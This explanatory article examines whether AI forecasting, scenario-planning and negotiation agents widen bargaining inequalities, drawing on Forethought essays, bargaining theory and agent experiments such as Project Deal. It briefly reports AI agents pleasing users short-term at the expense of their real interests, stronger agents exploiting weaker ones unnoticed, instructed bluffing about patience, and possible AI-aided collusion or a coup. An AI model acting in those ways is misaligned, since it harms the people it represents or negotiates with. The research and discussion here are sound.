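# Unequal access to AI forecasting, analysis and negotiation tools

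## What are AI sensemaking and negotiation tools, and why does it matter who has them first?

AI sensemaking and negotiation tools are programs, mostly built on large language models, that help people understand a situation and make agreements about it. Sensemaking tools forecast, explore scenarios or analyse public information to help users see what is happening or likely to happen. A negotiation agent bargains for one party. A mediator, human or AI, works for all the parties and looks for a deal they can all accept. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI are particularly interested in these tools because they hope companies and states could use them to reach agreements about AI itself. Some of them also worry that parties who are already powerful will get the best tools first and use them to win more from everyone else.

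### Four tools, from input to output

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series by Forethought, a research group that studies how society might navigate rapid AI progress. The series covers technologies that Forethought's researchers think near-term AI could support, from fact-checking aids to automated arbitration. Three of the four technologies that matter most for bargaining appear in the instalment on strategic awareness, *Design sketches* (February 2026).

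The simplest tool produces forecasts on request. In the sketch, a user types "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" That question is too vague for anyone to score an answer, so the system first turns it into several narrower questions whose answers will eventually be known. For each one, a specialised model looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for other evidence (perhaps including the user's private data) and produces a probability or a range. The user gets a short summary, with a warning about where the narrower questions differ from what they probably had in mind. Forethought judged in early 2026 that existing systems were already comparable to strong human forecasters. It also expects steady improvement, because forecasts can eventually be scored and developers can train on the scores. The systems are weakest in novel situations, which are often the ones people most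 want forecasts about.

Automated scenario planning starts with a description of a situation and something the user might do about it. The sketch uses the example of California seceding from the United States. The system fills in missing details, picks out the main actors and simulates what happens next. A model plays each actor, as in a role-playing game, and a "game master" model determines what their moves lead to. After hundreds of runs, the system gives likelihoods for the main outcomes, shows where small changes swung the result, and lets the user try other moves. A negotiator could use it to think through what happens if talks collapse. But a scenario about 2030 can't be checked until 2030, so a bias in the game master could affect every result without anyone noticing.

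The third tool automates open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public information. In Forethought's made-up example, a company blames a foreign state for a hack while its competitors blame an insider. The system checks both accounts against a database of facts and earlier inferences about the organisations involved, then reports how likely each account is and which evidence supports it. It gives the company's account a 23% probability and the competitors' account 77%. Anyone with inside information still has a big advantage over a user of this tool. Because the tool makes public facts easier to analyse, organisations also have a new reason to choose carefully which facts they disclose.

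Negotiation is the most elaborate case. Forethought imagines AI agents that find complicated bargains in minutes, working through a neutral mediator system run by a trusted third party. Suppose a town council is bargaining with a company that wants to build a data centre nearby. The council gives its agent the planning documents and answers questions about its priorities, such as how it weighs noise at night against tax revenue. The company briefs its own agent. The council's agent can tell the mediator in confidence that the town would take less money in return for a firm limit on water use, and the mediator can look for terms that use this fact without revealing it. If an important point comes up that the agent can't judge, it asks the council. At the end, the council receives a proposed agreement and an explanation of the trade-offs, including why it would be hard to get more.

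The proposal says this system is not ready for high-stakes use. Nobody can yet offer the security that a treaty negotiation would need, or guarantee that an agent will serve its user's real interests rather than just please the user in the short term. There is also a theoretical limit, which is that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator unless the mediator is designed in a way that misses many good deals.

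### Why people worried about AI risk want them soon

Many of these people see the danger from AI partly as a coordination failure. Two AI companies might each prefer that both slow down for long enough to test their systems properly, but if neither trusts the other to do so, both keep going. States can face the same problem. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that automated negotiation could help AI labs and nations find alternatives to racing, especially when time is short, there are many parties or nobody can speak openly. Forecasting systems with good track records might bring rivals' expectations closer together. Some deals fail only because nobody can check compliance, and an AI inspector might be able to do that without leaking what it sees.

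Another argument is that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from people who underestimate it, since very few powerful people want one. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) gives its author's personal estimate that the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. That estimate explains why someone whose main concern is AI safety would spend time on forecasting software.

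Forethought argues that when AI capabilities change a lot within months, a small speed-up can decide whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it addresses. That is a reason to hurry, even though companies will presumably build most of these tools eventually without encouragement. The 2025 piece suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already make this kind of work a focus. It adds that one group can speed up a useful tool alone, whereas slowing down a harmful one often takes wide agreement.

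This programme is awkward because an effort to make AI development safer would begin by equipping the parties whose advantage other people fear. If the decisions of frontier AI companies and governments matter most, they are the users to win over first. The 2024 essay openly calls for impressing them with AI advice as soon as possible, so that they start investing in it.

### The worry as an argument

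An incumbent is a party that already holds power when the tools arrive, such as a leading AI company, a rich state or a large firm. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses when it answers or acts, which the user pays for. The access gap between two parties is the time between their first uses of a given level of AI capability. If a company's staff start working with a new model in January and a small charity first gets an equally capable one in July, the access gap is six months.

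The worry then runs as follows:

1. Incumbents get the strongest tools first.
2. Stronger tools win better terms.
3. The lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. So the tools widen existing inequalities of bargaining power.

Forethought expected in 2024 that frontier companies and governments would have a big advantage when AI capable of transforming society first appears, because they control the frontier models and the algorithms behind them. In its February 2026 sketches, Forethought also expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users of strategic tools at first, because the tools take time to learn and may need large inference budgets. The public would benefit mostly indirectly, for instance through better news reporting.

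*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) covers the second step most fully. It distinguishes between whether users have an AI agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. It also argues that agents create a different kind of divide from earlier technologies. Unlike old and new computers, agents negotiate with each other, and the weaker agent's owner could get less of the surplus, which is the value a deal creates beyond what the parties would have without it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites some early evidence that the party with the less capable agent predictably loses out.

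For the third step, Sharp and colleagues warn that patterns of use become much harder to change once they settle, and that early advantages can compound. They also raise the possibility that states will sell weaker export versions of their agents and keep the best ones at home. How long a lead must last before it matters depends on the deal. A six-month lead matters little in a market where people renegotiate every week, but it could matter a lot if the parties sign a thirty-year contract during that time.

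The conclusion depends on all three steps, and each could fail separately. If a cheap model already gets a tenant nearly everything a skilled bargainer could get in a rental negotiation, it hardly matters that the landlord has a better one. Step 2 then fails for that kind of deal, even if steps 1 and 3 are true. Sharp and colleagues similarly allow that where the gains from better models taper off, a good-enough model may serve for most everyday purposes, while frontier models keep their edge in the most valuable ones.

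### What Forethought concedes, and why it would build them anyway

Forethought calls its strategic tools "double-edged swords" and says they are most likely to do good if many people have them. It concedes that if spending more on inference compute keeps improving the tools' results, the rich could get richer, because those who can afford the strongest foresight could use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others.

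Recent models make that condition easier to meet. James Tillman, writing for Forethought (2026) in November, says that early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, probably stopped improving once they had used about as much computing power on a task as they ever had on one in training. Since around the end of 2025, some models seem to keep improving well past that point. Tillman describes an experiment that shows the difference on a small scale. Researchers trained a small model on competition mathematics, with up to about 24,000 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per problem. With ordinary training, its exam score levelled off at about 30%, however much longer they let it run. When they trained it to work in chunks and discard most of its earlier notes, it reached about 35% at 128,000 tokens and was still rising. The five extra points took roughly five times as much reasoning.

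Tillman expects the effect to be strongest where a model can detect partial progress, as in mathematics or computer hacking. This is harder in bargaining, because halfway through a negotiation it is hard to tell whether the last concession was wise. Long-range political forecasts give no feedback for years. Money can already buy better answers in some fields, with little sign of a ceiling, but whether the same holds for negotiation needs to be tested.

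The series makes a similar concession about tools for negotiation, arbitration and group decisions. Businesses have a commercial reason to adopt these early. Governments and the wider public feel less of that pressure, and diplomacy may be slower still. Since the tools could be expensive to run, they might by default help wealthy actors most and neglect the coordination problems of whole societies. The series also mentions harmful uses, including collusion between AI companies and, at the extreme, a small group plotting a coup. In a separate essay on how AI could affect public understanding, Forethought says that access to the best systems and to computing power will probably be unequal, and that this "favours abuse". In one future it sketches, companies and nations with a lot of compute easily outmanoeuvre the people who try to hold them to account.

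The case for building these tools is that somebody almost certainly will anyway, because they are so useful. Without early involvement from people who worry about the risks, the builders would take less care and the tools would reach fewer people. Starting early would let careful builders influence which versions exist and how quickly they spread.

This reasoning holds only if its claim about distribution is right. Careful builders who bring a tool forward by a year change who holds an advantage if they also get it to trade unions and small states. If the first customers are the same banks and ministries that would have bought it anyway, the builders have mainly made it available sooner. Forethought calls its view that strategic tools will do more good than harm a best guess and a judgement call "worth revisiting", and its researchers also treat the balance of good and harm from coordination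 tools as an open question.

### The hope on the other side

The same tools may also narrow the gap. Large organisations and intelligence agencies know more than the rest of society partly because good analysis takes skilled people a lot of time. Forethought hopes that automation will make such analysis cheap and routine. Sharp and colleagues similarly argue that agents could do work that used to require expensive experts, such as comparing offers, spotting deceptive prices or pursuing a benefit claim through a bureaucracy. A competent adviser may be worth far more to a tenant or small supplier, who often has none, than a slightly better one is to a large firm that already has lawyers and analysts.

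The hope and the worry can both be right at different times, because AI tools may first widen the gap between two sides and later narrow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's advice in a negotiation rates 80 out of 100 and a small town's rates 20, a gap of 60. The firm gets a new AI tool and moves to 95, which widens the gap to 75. Later the town gets a weaker tool that lifts it to 70. The firm still has better advice, but the gap is now 25, much smaller than before either side had AI. This generously assumes that the town can use the tool about as well as the firm can. Sharp and colleagues note that people with equal access can get very different results, depending on their skills and knowledge.

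It is also unclear what to compare the outcome with. Societies already tolerate large differences in who can afford a good lawyer, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between agents is any more troubling than existing inequalities. Agents might reduce some of these, such as the power that online platforms hold over their users. In the example of the firm and the town, the damage occurs while only the firm has the tool, and its extent depends on how long that period lasts and what the town signs during it.

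## How can a better tool change the terms of a bargain?

A better tool can make a deal more valuable to everyone, improve what its owner would get without a deal, or win its owner a larger share of the gain. Only the third effect necessarily takes something from the other side, so we can't tell whether the weaker side ends up better or worse off just from knowing that stronger tools win better terms. Economists use a simple formula to separate these effects.

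### A formula for dividing the gain

Suppose a data centre deal would be worth $100 million in total to the town council and the company bargaining over it. Without a deal, the town would make $20 million by renting out the land as a car park, and the company would make $20 million by serving its customers from rented computers. These amounts are their fallbacks. Negotiators call a party's best option without a deal its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The surplus is what the deal adds to the fallbacks, here $60 million (100 − 20 − 20). A party's bargaining weight is the fraction of the surplus it gets, between 0 and 1.

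The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would choose the deal that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible. He assumed that they were equally skilled, and when they are dividing money this gives an even split. The weighted version drops the assumption of equal skill. If the company has weight a and gains x out of a surplus S, the solution maximises x^a × (S − x)^(1 − a), and a little calculus gives x = aS. The weaker side therefore gets

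d_w + (1 − a)(V − d_w − d_s)

where V is the deal's total value, d_w and d_s are the weaker and stronger sides' fallbacks, and a is the stronger side's weight. With a = 0.5, the town and the company each get 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50.

There is some reason to trust the formula as a description of what bargainers do. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents two models of a pair of people who take turns making offers. In one model they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because talks might break down. Both models lead to Nash's solution as these pressures become very small. But the formula takes the weight as given. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the theory, deliberately leaves out how someone can become a better bargainer, which is what the buyer of an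 AI negotiator wants to know.

### A smaller share, or less than before

Now suppose the company gets a strong AI tool and the town doesn't. The tool finds a better design, perhaps one that heats the town's swimming pool with waste heat, and this raises the total value to 120. The tool also bargains well, so the company's weight goes up. The table shows the results in several cases.

| Case | Total value | Company's fallback | Company's weight | Town gets | Company gets |
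|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Modest bargaining edge | 120 | 20 | 0.6 | 52 | 68 |
| Town breaks even | 120 | 20 | 0.625 | 50 | 70 |
| Large bargaining edge | 120 | 20 | 0.7 | 44 | 76 |
| Modest edge and a better fallback | 120 | 35 | 0.6 | 46 | 74 |

People often conflate the complaint that the town gets less than the company with the complaint that the town is worse off than before the tools existed. If the company's edge is modest, only the first is true, since the town gets 16 less than the company but 2 more than before. If the edge is large, both are true. The difference matters for policy, because a ban on the company's tool would leave the town 2 worse off when the edge is modest and 6 better off when it is large.

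If the fallbacks don't change, the town gains only when the surplus grows enough to offset the town's smaller share. The surplus has to grow by more than a quarter at a weight of 0.6 and by more than two thirds at 0.7.

It is uncertain how much AI tools add to the surplus, but Liang and Xu (2026) offer one useful measurement. For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents built on nine language models. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the weakest group of models captured 91.0% of the value that a perfect deal would have created, and the strongest captured 98.9%, about 9% more. If the company's tool increased the surplus by only that proportion, from 60 to about 65, the town would lose out once the company's weight passed 0.54. The gain could be larger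 in a negotiation over noise, water, tax and jobs, which probably leaves more room to invent better terms than a simple supply contract does. Still, the example's increase from 100 to 120 is a generous assumption.

A smaller share can also be harmful in itself if the parties are rivals. Two competing firms or states may care less about how much each gained than about which can now outspend the other.

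In the last row of the table, the company's fallback rises to 35 and the town gets 46, even though the company's weight is the same as in the case where the town got 52. This is right if the tool improves what the company earns while there is no deal, for instance by getting more out of its rented computers. But if the tool instead finds another site worth 35, which the company can only have by walking away, the town still gets 52. Binmore and colleagues explain that such an exit option makes no difference unless it beats what its owner would get by bargaining, and the company already expects 68 from a deal with the town. If the other site were worth 75, the company would get 75 and the town the remaining 45.

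That result assumes old-fashioned bargaining, in which nobody can leave without first hearing an offer. The survey describes a variant in which a player can leave after the other side refuses an offer. This variant is meant for markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone. It has several solutions, and in some of them the other side believes the threat to leave. Fast deals between AI agents may be more like the telephone case, which makes it harder to say how much a tool that searches for alternatives is worth.

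### Where the weight comes from

The best-known explanation is patience. In a model by Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two players divide a pie of size 1 by taking turns to propose a split. Delay makes the pie worth less to them. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a slice in the next round at 90% of the same slice now. A sensible proposer offers the other player exactly what that player could get by refusing and waiting, and the other accepts straight away. If the first proposer's discount factor is δ1 and the other player's is δ2, the first proposer gets

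(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

When both factors are 0.9, the first proposer's share is about 53%, which is above half because of the advantage of going first. If the first proposer is more patient, with a factor of 0.95, the share rises to 69%. The players agree immediately in this model, but the more patient one does better because both know that waiting would hurt the other more.

As the time between offers shrinks, it stops mattering who goes first, and the first player's weight becomes r2/(r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the rates at which the first and second players lose value through delay. In the town's case, a company weight of 0.6 would mean that the town loses value 1.5 times as fast as the company, relative to what each has at stake. The town would fall below its original 50 if that ratio went above 5 to 3.

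AI could shift this balance by making it cheap to keep bargaining. Rubinstein also studied players who pay a fixed cost for each round, instead of the pie losing a percentage of its value. A first proposer with even a slightly lower cost than the other player gets the whole pie, while one with a higher cost gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost for one round. A council that pays lawyers by the hour could therefore be at a serious disadvantage against a company whose agent can bargain all week for a few dollars. But these extreme outcomes depend on each player knowing the other's costs. Binmore and colleagues show that many different splits are possible when one player is unsure of the other's costs.

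Some evidence suggests that patience also affects bargains between AI agents. Liang and Xu told their agents how patient each side was. This announced patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that came from the features they deliberately changed. They point out that a firm can instruct its agent to act more patient than the firm really is. In their experiment, though, both agents took the announced figures as true, whereas a council has no reason to believe a company that says it can wait for ever. Exaggerating patience would work better if the company could prove that its agent's instructions were fixed.

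Fear of losing the deal can also act like a lower bargaining weight. In an example from Miklánek's lecture slides, *Game Theory*, one bargainer is cautious and gets less satisfaction from each extra dollar than from the last. If that satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, and both fallbacks are zero, Nash's original solution gives the cautious party only a third of the total. Small towns and individual workers are more likely to be in this position than large firms, which make many deals and can do without a few of them.

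A tool can also reveal the other side's limit, the worst terms it would accept. Suppose the company can make the town one final offer on the deal worth 120, but doesn't know whether the town's fallback is 20 or 40 and thinks the two equally likely. The town would certainly accept an offer just above 40, which would leave the company nearly 80. An offer just above 20 would leave the company nearly 100 if the town accepted, but only its own fallback of 20 if the town refused, for an average of about 60. So the company offers just over 40. Now suppose the company uses an AI tool to work out from the town's published budgets that its fallback is really 20. The company can then offer just over 20, and the town gets about 20 less than before, although the deal is still worth 120.

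The same kind of knowledge has helped weaker parties in ordinary markets. *How the Internet Lowers Prices* (Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, 2005) found that the internet reduced what Americans paid for cars, partly by helping buyers learn the dealer's invoice price. *Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (Grennan and Swanson, 2016) studied American hospitals that gained access to price information at different times. For supplies that doctors choose by preference, hospitals saved an average of 3.9% on brands they had been buying in large quantities at high prices. For commodities, the average saving was 1.6%. The published version (Grennan and Swanson, 2020) adds that slow-changing contracts limited the savings. These savings are percentages of the price, so they could still be a large part of the surplus if the seller's margin was thin. The hospitals that had been getting bad deals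 gained most, which supports the hope that cheap analysis will help the side that knows least.

Finally, a party with many agents can hold many talks at once. Binmore and colleagues compare two ways for a seller to deal with two buyers, when the good is worth 160 to the first buyer, 100 to the second and nothing to the seller. If both buyers hear the seller's offers and can make offers at the same time, the price is about 100. If the seller phones them one at a time, it is about 80, the same as if the second buyer didn't exist. The seller gains nothing by threatening to call the second buyer, who would pay only about 50 in a separate conversation. If the first buyer valued the good at 240, the price would be about 120 either way.

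A company could use the same method on towns. With one team of human negotiators, it might talk to its preferred site and keep another in reserve. With enough AI agents, it could bargain with ten councils at once and tell each about the others. Sharp and colleagues compare having many agents to directing a workforce, but note that the benefit of adding more can drop sharply when the agents are very similar.

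Parallel bargaining also reaches people who never used to face a negotiator. Walmart has deployed AI agents on small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Liang and Xu note that automation can extend bargaining to suppliers that a firm couldn't afford to negotiate with one by one. Some of these suppliers may get terms that suit them better than the standard contract did, but others may end up worse off because the firm now pushes down prices it used to accept.

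### When the weaker side refuses to deal

Knowing more than the other side can backfire if the other side is aware of it. Akerlof's classic paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) demonstrates this with used cars. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. Only the owner knows how good a particular car is. At a price of 1, the cars for sale are those worth between 0 and 1 to their owners, or 0.5 on average. The average car for sale is then worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Cutting the price to 0.5 doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and the average value to owners falls to 0.25. The same thing happens at every price, so no car is sold, even though each one is worth more to buyers than to its owner. The sellers would be better off if they knew as little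 about their cars as the buyers do.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves a stronger result for people whose only reason to trade is to bet on what they know. It assumes that they have already made every worthwhile trade, dislike risk and agree on how to interpret new evidence. Each person then receives some private information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is acceptable to all (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), no trade takes place. When a trade would serve only as a bet, the other side's eagerness to make it is a reason to decline.

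Their example shows how much reasoning this takes. Two people can bet a dollar on which of two things will happen. The evidence takes one of five values, and each person learns only roughly which. Suppose the true value is 3. The first person knows that it is 3 or 4, the second knows that it is 2 or 3, and each calculates a two-thirds chance of winning. Naive people accept the bet. They still accept if each checks whether the other is willing, because the answer is yes and seems to add nothing. They need to work out what the other's acceptance would mean in every possible case. If the value were 1, the second person would know it and refuse. So if the first person knew only that the value was 1 or 2, the second's acceptance would show that it was 2, which makes the bet a bad one for the first. Repeating this reasoning rules out every case except 3, where the real odds are even and anyone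 even slightly averse to risk would refuse.

Unlike pure bets, most negotiations can leave both sides better off, which limits how far refusal can protect the weaker side. Even Akerlof's market would work if buyers valued each car at more than twice what its owner did, since the average car would then be worth its price to them. A large enough surplus makes it worthwhile for the less informed side to trade. Refusal can also help against someone who knows more about the value of what is being traded, but it is little use against someone who is just better at bargaining. When the company's weight is 0.7, the town gets 44, which is 6 less than before the tool existed but more than the 20 it would get by walking away. It should sign unless it can find another buyer or a better adviser.

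People also often fail to refuse when they should. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman that has the same structure as Akerlof's market. Participants bid for a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely. The shares are worth 50% more to the bidder. Only the owners know the value, and they accept any bid that at least matches it. A bid of $60 therefore succeeds only when the shares are worth between $0 and $60 to the owners, an average of $30. That makes them worth an average of $45 to the bidder, who loses $15. Every positive bid loses money on average, yet over 90% of participants made one, and most bid between $50 and $75. In a follow-up, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw their results after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

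To test whether bidders overbid just because they misjudge their opponents, Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the opponent. Participants bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards on a screen, under the same payment rules, and many still bid too much. When the researchers presented the choice as a set of simple lotteries, so that nobody had to think through what a successful bid would imply, about 80% chose correctly. This is encouraging for AI advice, because a cheap tool could rewrite choices this way for a council or a small supplier.

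Weak AI agents can make similar mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions included the formulas for calculating profit. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. An automatic check on profit before signing would catch these errors, but it would miss a contract that is profitable yet much worse than the one a better agent would have got.

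### Advantages that nobody notices

All of this protection depends on the weaker side at least suspecting that it is at a disadvantage. The town compares the offer of 44 with its fallback of 20 and may be quite pleased, because it doesn't know that an evenly matched negotiation would have got it 50. In *Project Deal*, an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, the people with weaker agents got worse deals and did not notice.

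Standard models allow people to be unsure which possibility is true, but assume that everyone knows what the possibilities are. *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) drops this assumption and shows that people who start from the same beliefs may then make speculative trades that the standard theory would rule out. It still can't be common certainty among them that they all strictly prefer to trade. But a council that has never considered that the company might have a private forecast of land prices has no reason to ask what the company's eagerness to buy means.

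Suspicion also gives the stronger side a reason to behave better. In Akerlof's market, a dealer who can tell good cars from bad and guarantee their quality can make a profit, because the guarantee brings back buyers who would otherwise stay away. A company that knows the town is wary might likewise share its forecasts, or promise the town a cut of any later rise in the land's value. If the town suspects nothing, it will sign without either, and the company has no commercial reason to offer them.

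## Do people with stronger AI negotiators get better deals?

People whose agent uses a much stronger model than the other side's usually get better deals, if everything else is equal. In experiments with second-hand goods, supply contracts and invented games, agents built on stronger models tended to get better prices or a larger share of the surplus. But the instructions people give their agents can matter as much as the model, some very capable models bargain badly, and more reasoning time hasn't reliably helped. All the experiments involved small sums or imaginary money.

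### An office market with two grades of agent

The closest thing to a field test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market for employees' second-hand belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 people from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Using the answers as instructions, the agents advertised items, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without checking with the people they represented. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants then met to hand over the goods.

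Those results came from one of four markets that ran side by side, with the same people and belongings. In the real market and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about this until the end. Because the models were assigned at random, it's unlikely that people with Opus simply had better things to sell.

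In the two mixed markets, people made about two more deals when an Opus agent represented them than when a Haiku agent did, and they got better prices. Opus agents got $3.64 more on average for the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid an estimated $2.45 less. Each effect was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. If the two effects add up, as the estimate assumes, an item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, the same person bought the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

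The price estimate covers only completed sales. Anthropic points out that it may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals. The agent's owner gains whether the agent bargains better or finds better deals, but only finding a keener buyer increases the combined gain to buyer and seller.

The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair and each end meant unfair to one side, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. When they answered the survey, they could see their results from all four markets but didn't know which model had produced which. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

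This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation. People were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, so an unwanted purchase could lower a ranking even if the price was good. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Still, if people can't tell which agent served them better when they see the results side by side, they are even less likely to notice in an ordinary market, where they see only one result.

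The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice. The company says it didn't make the market especially competitive. Agents working for rival firms might press a weaker opponent harder than these agents did.

### When only one side upgrades

*Project Deal* tracked prices, so it doesn't show how much value the stronger agents added to the deals. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, measured both the total value and who got it. The researchers ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which the agents divided up a set of items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together how to pay for shared projects. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

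The more capable an agent was, the more it increased the total value and the more it took from weaker opponents. The change from fair to exploitative play happened within the range of current frontier models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that nobody will be worse off.

A Princeton senior thesis with the same title (2026) describes the standards of fairness that an earlier version of this work used to judge whether a result was exploitative. For the items and the treaty, it compares each agent's result with Nash's bargaining solution. For the shared projects, a result is fair if each party contributes according to how much it values a project. An agent that gets more than its fair amount is counted as exploiting the others.

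The two versions give different impressions of treaties. In the conference paper, outcomes were more stable across capability gaps in treaty bargaining than in the other games, but in the thesis, the strongest signs of exploitation were in dividing items and in diplomatic accords. Both could be true if stronger agents take a lot in treaty talks whether the gap is moderate or large. Either way, these results are weak evidence that diplomacy will be safe from unequal tools. The thesis also includes preliminary games with more than two agents, where the stronger agents' advantage could persist or even grow as the agents formed coalitions or settled on an obvious compromise.

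The supply-contract experiment by Liang and Xu shows more precisely whether the weaker side ends up with less than before. They paired models with copies of themselves, and also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargain with its less capable GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

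In the two mixed pairings, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the seller, while GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 earned the extra $251 partly by holding out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds instead of 2.03.

If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and only the seller switches to GPT-5.2, the buyer's share of the surplus falls from 41.9% to 35.2%. The surplus would have to grow by 19% to make up for this, but the agents were already capturing about 96% of the value the contract could create, so the buyer ends up with less than before. If the buyer then upgrades too, its share recovers only to 37.9%. The remaining gap is small and might be partly chance, but it suggests that giving both sides the same model doesn't always restore the original split.

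The table also suggests that using the weaker model hurts sellers more than buyers. A buyer who uses it against a GPT-5.2 seller loses 2.7 percentage points of the surplus, while a seller who uses it against a GPT-5.2 buyer loses 14.4 points.

An earlier experiment, on models that have since been surpassed, found the same pattern. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the average price rose by 1–2% when a weaker model was the buyer and fell by 7–14% when a weaker model was the seller. The paper describes the 7–14% as lost profit, but it is a change in the sale price, so the loss as a percentage of profit would be larger. The average sale was worth about $1.4 million, so property must dominate these averages. They also come from only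 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal.

Sellers and buyers gained about equally from having Opus in *Project Deal*, so this may not be a general rule. If it holds in business, a small supplier selling to a large company would be at greater risk than a shopper. Maersk and Vodafone, like Walmart, already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyer agents with bigger budgets got smaller discounts, because they tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points. Some of this difference is automatic, since a buyer with a small budget can only complete a purchase if the price is low. But some agents also told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the list price. A rich user with a careless agent could therefore do worse than a poorer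 user with the same agent.

### Where the advantage comes from

A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it bargains. Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 negotiations between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the three companies' top models. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the pair captured at least 98% of the value available, so all three could handle the contract. But when they bargained with each other, Gemini got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen kept only 27% as a seller. Swapping which company's model was selling changed the split by 7–18 percentage points, about as much as the 17-point difference between the two mixed pairings in the table.

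Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider is a more reliable predictor of who gains than its capability rank. Their ranking is crude because it uses each model's place in its own company's range, which treats the three top models as equals. If Qwen3-Max was a weaker model overall, some of the apparent provider effect is an effect of capability. But differences in capability can't explain the results when models bargained with copies of themselves. Buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Both sides in each of these negotiations were equally capable, so the models must have had tendencies that favoured one role. A firm that chose its negotiator from a general leaderboard could end up with a poor seller.

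The successful models seem to have won partly by asking for a lot at the start. Gemini's first offers claimed 82–92% of the surplus, while Qwen as a seller tended to add a margin to its costs. In *Project Deal*, an Opus agent advertised a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent advertised the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

Knowing what the other side wants seems to help much less than one might expect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent valued some terms more than others. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one agent a ranked list of the other's priorities. They scored the results from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for an agent's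 ideal deal.

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the seller clearly didn't gain. The share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much.

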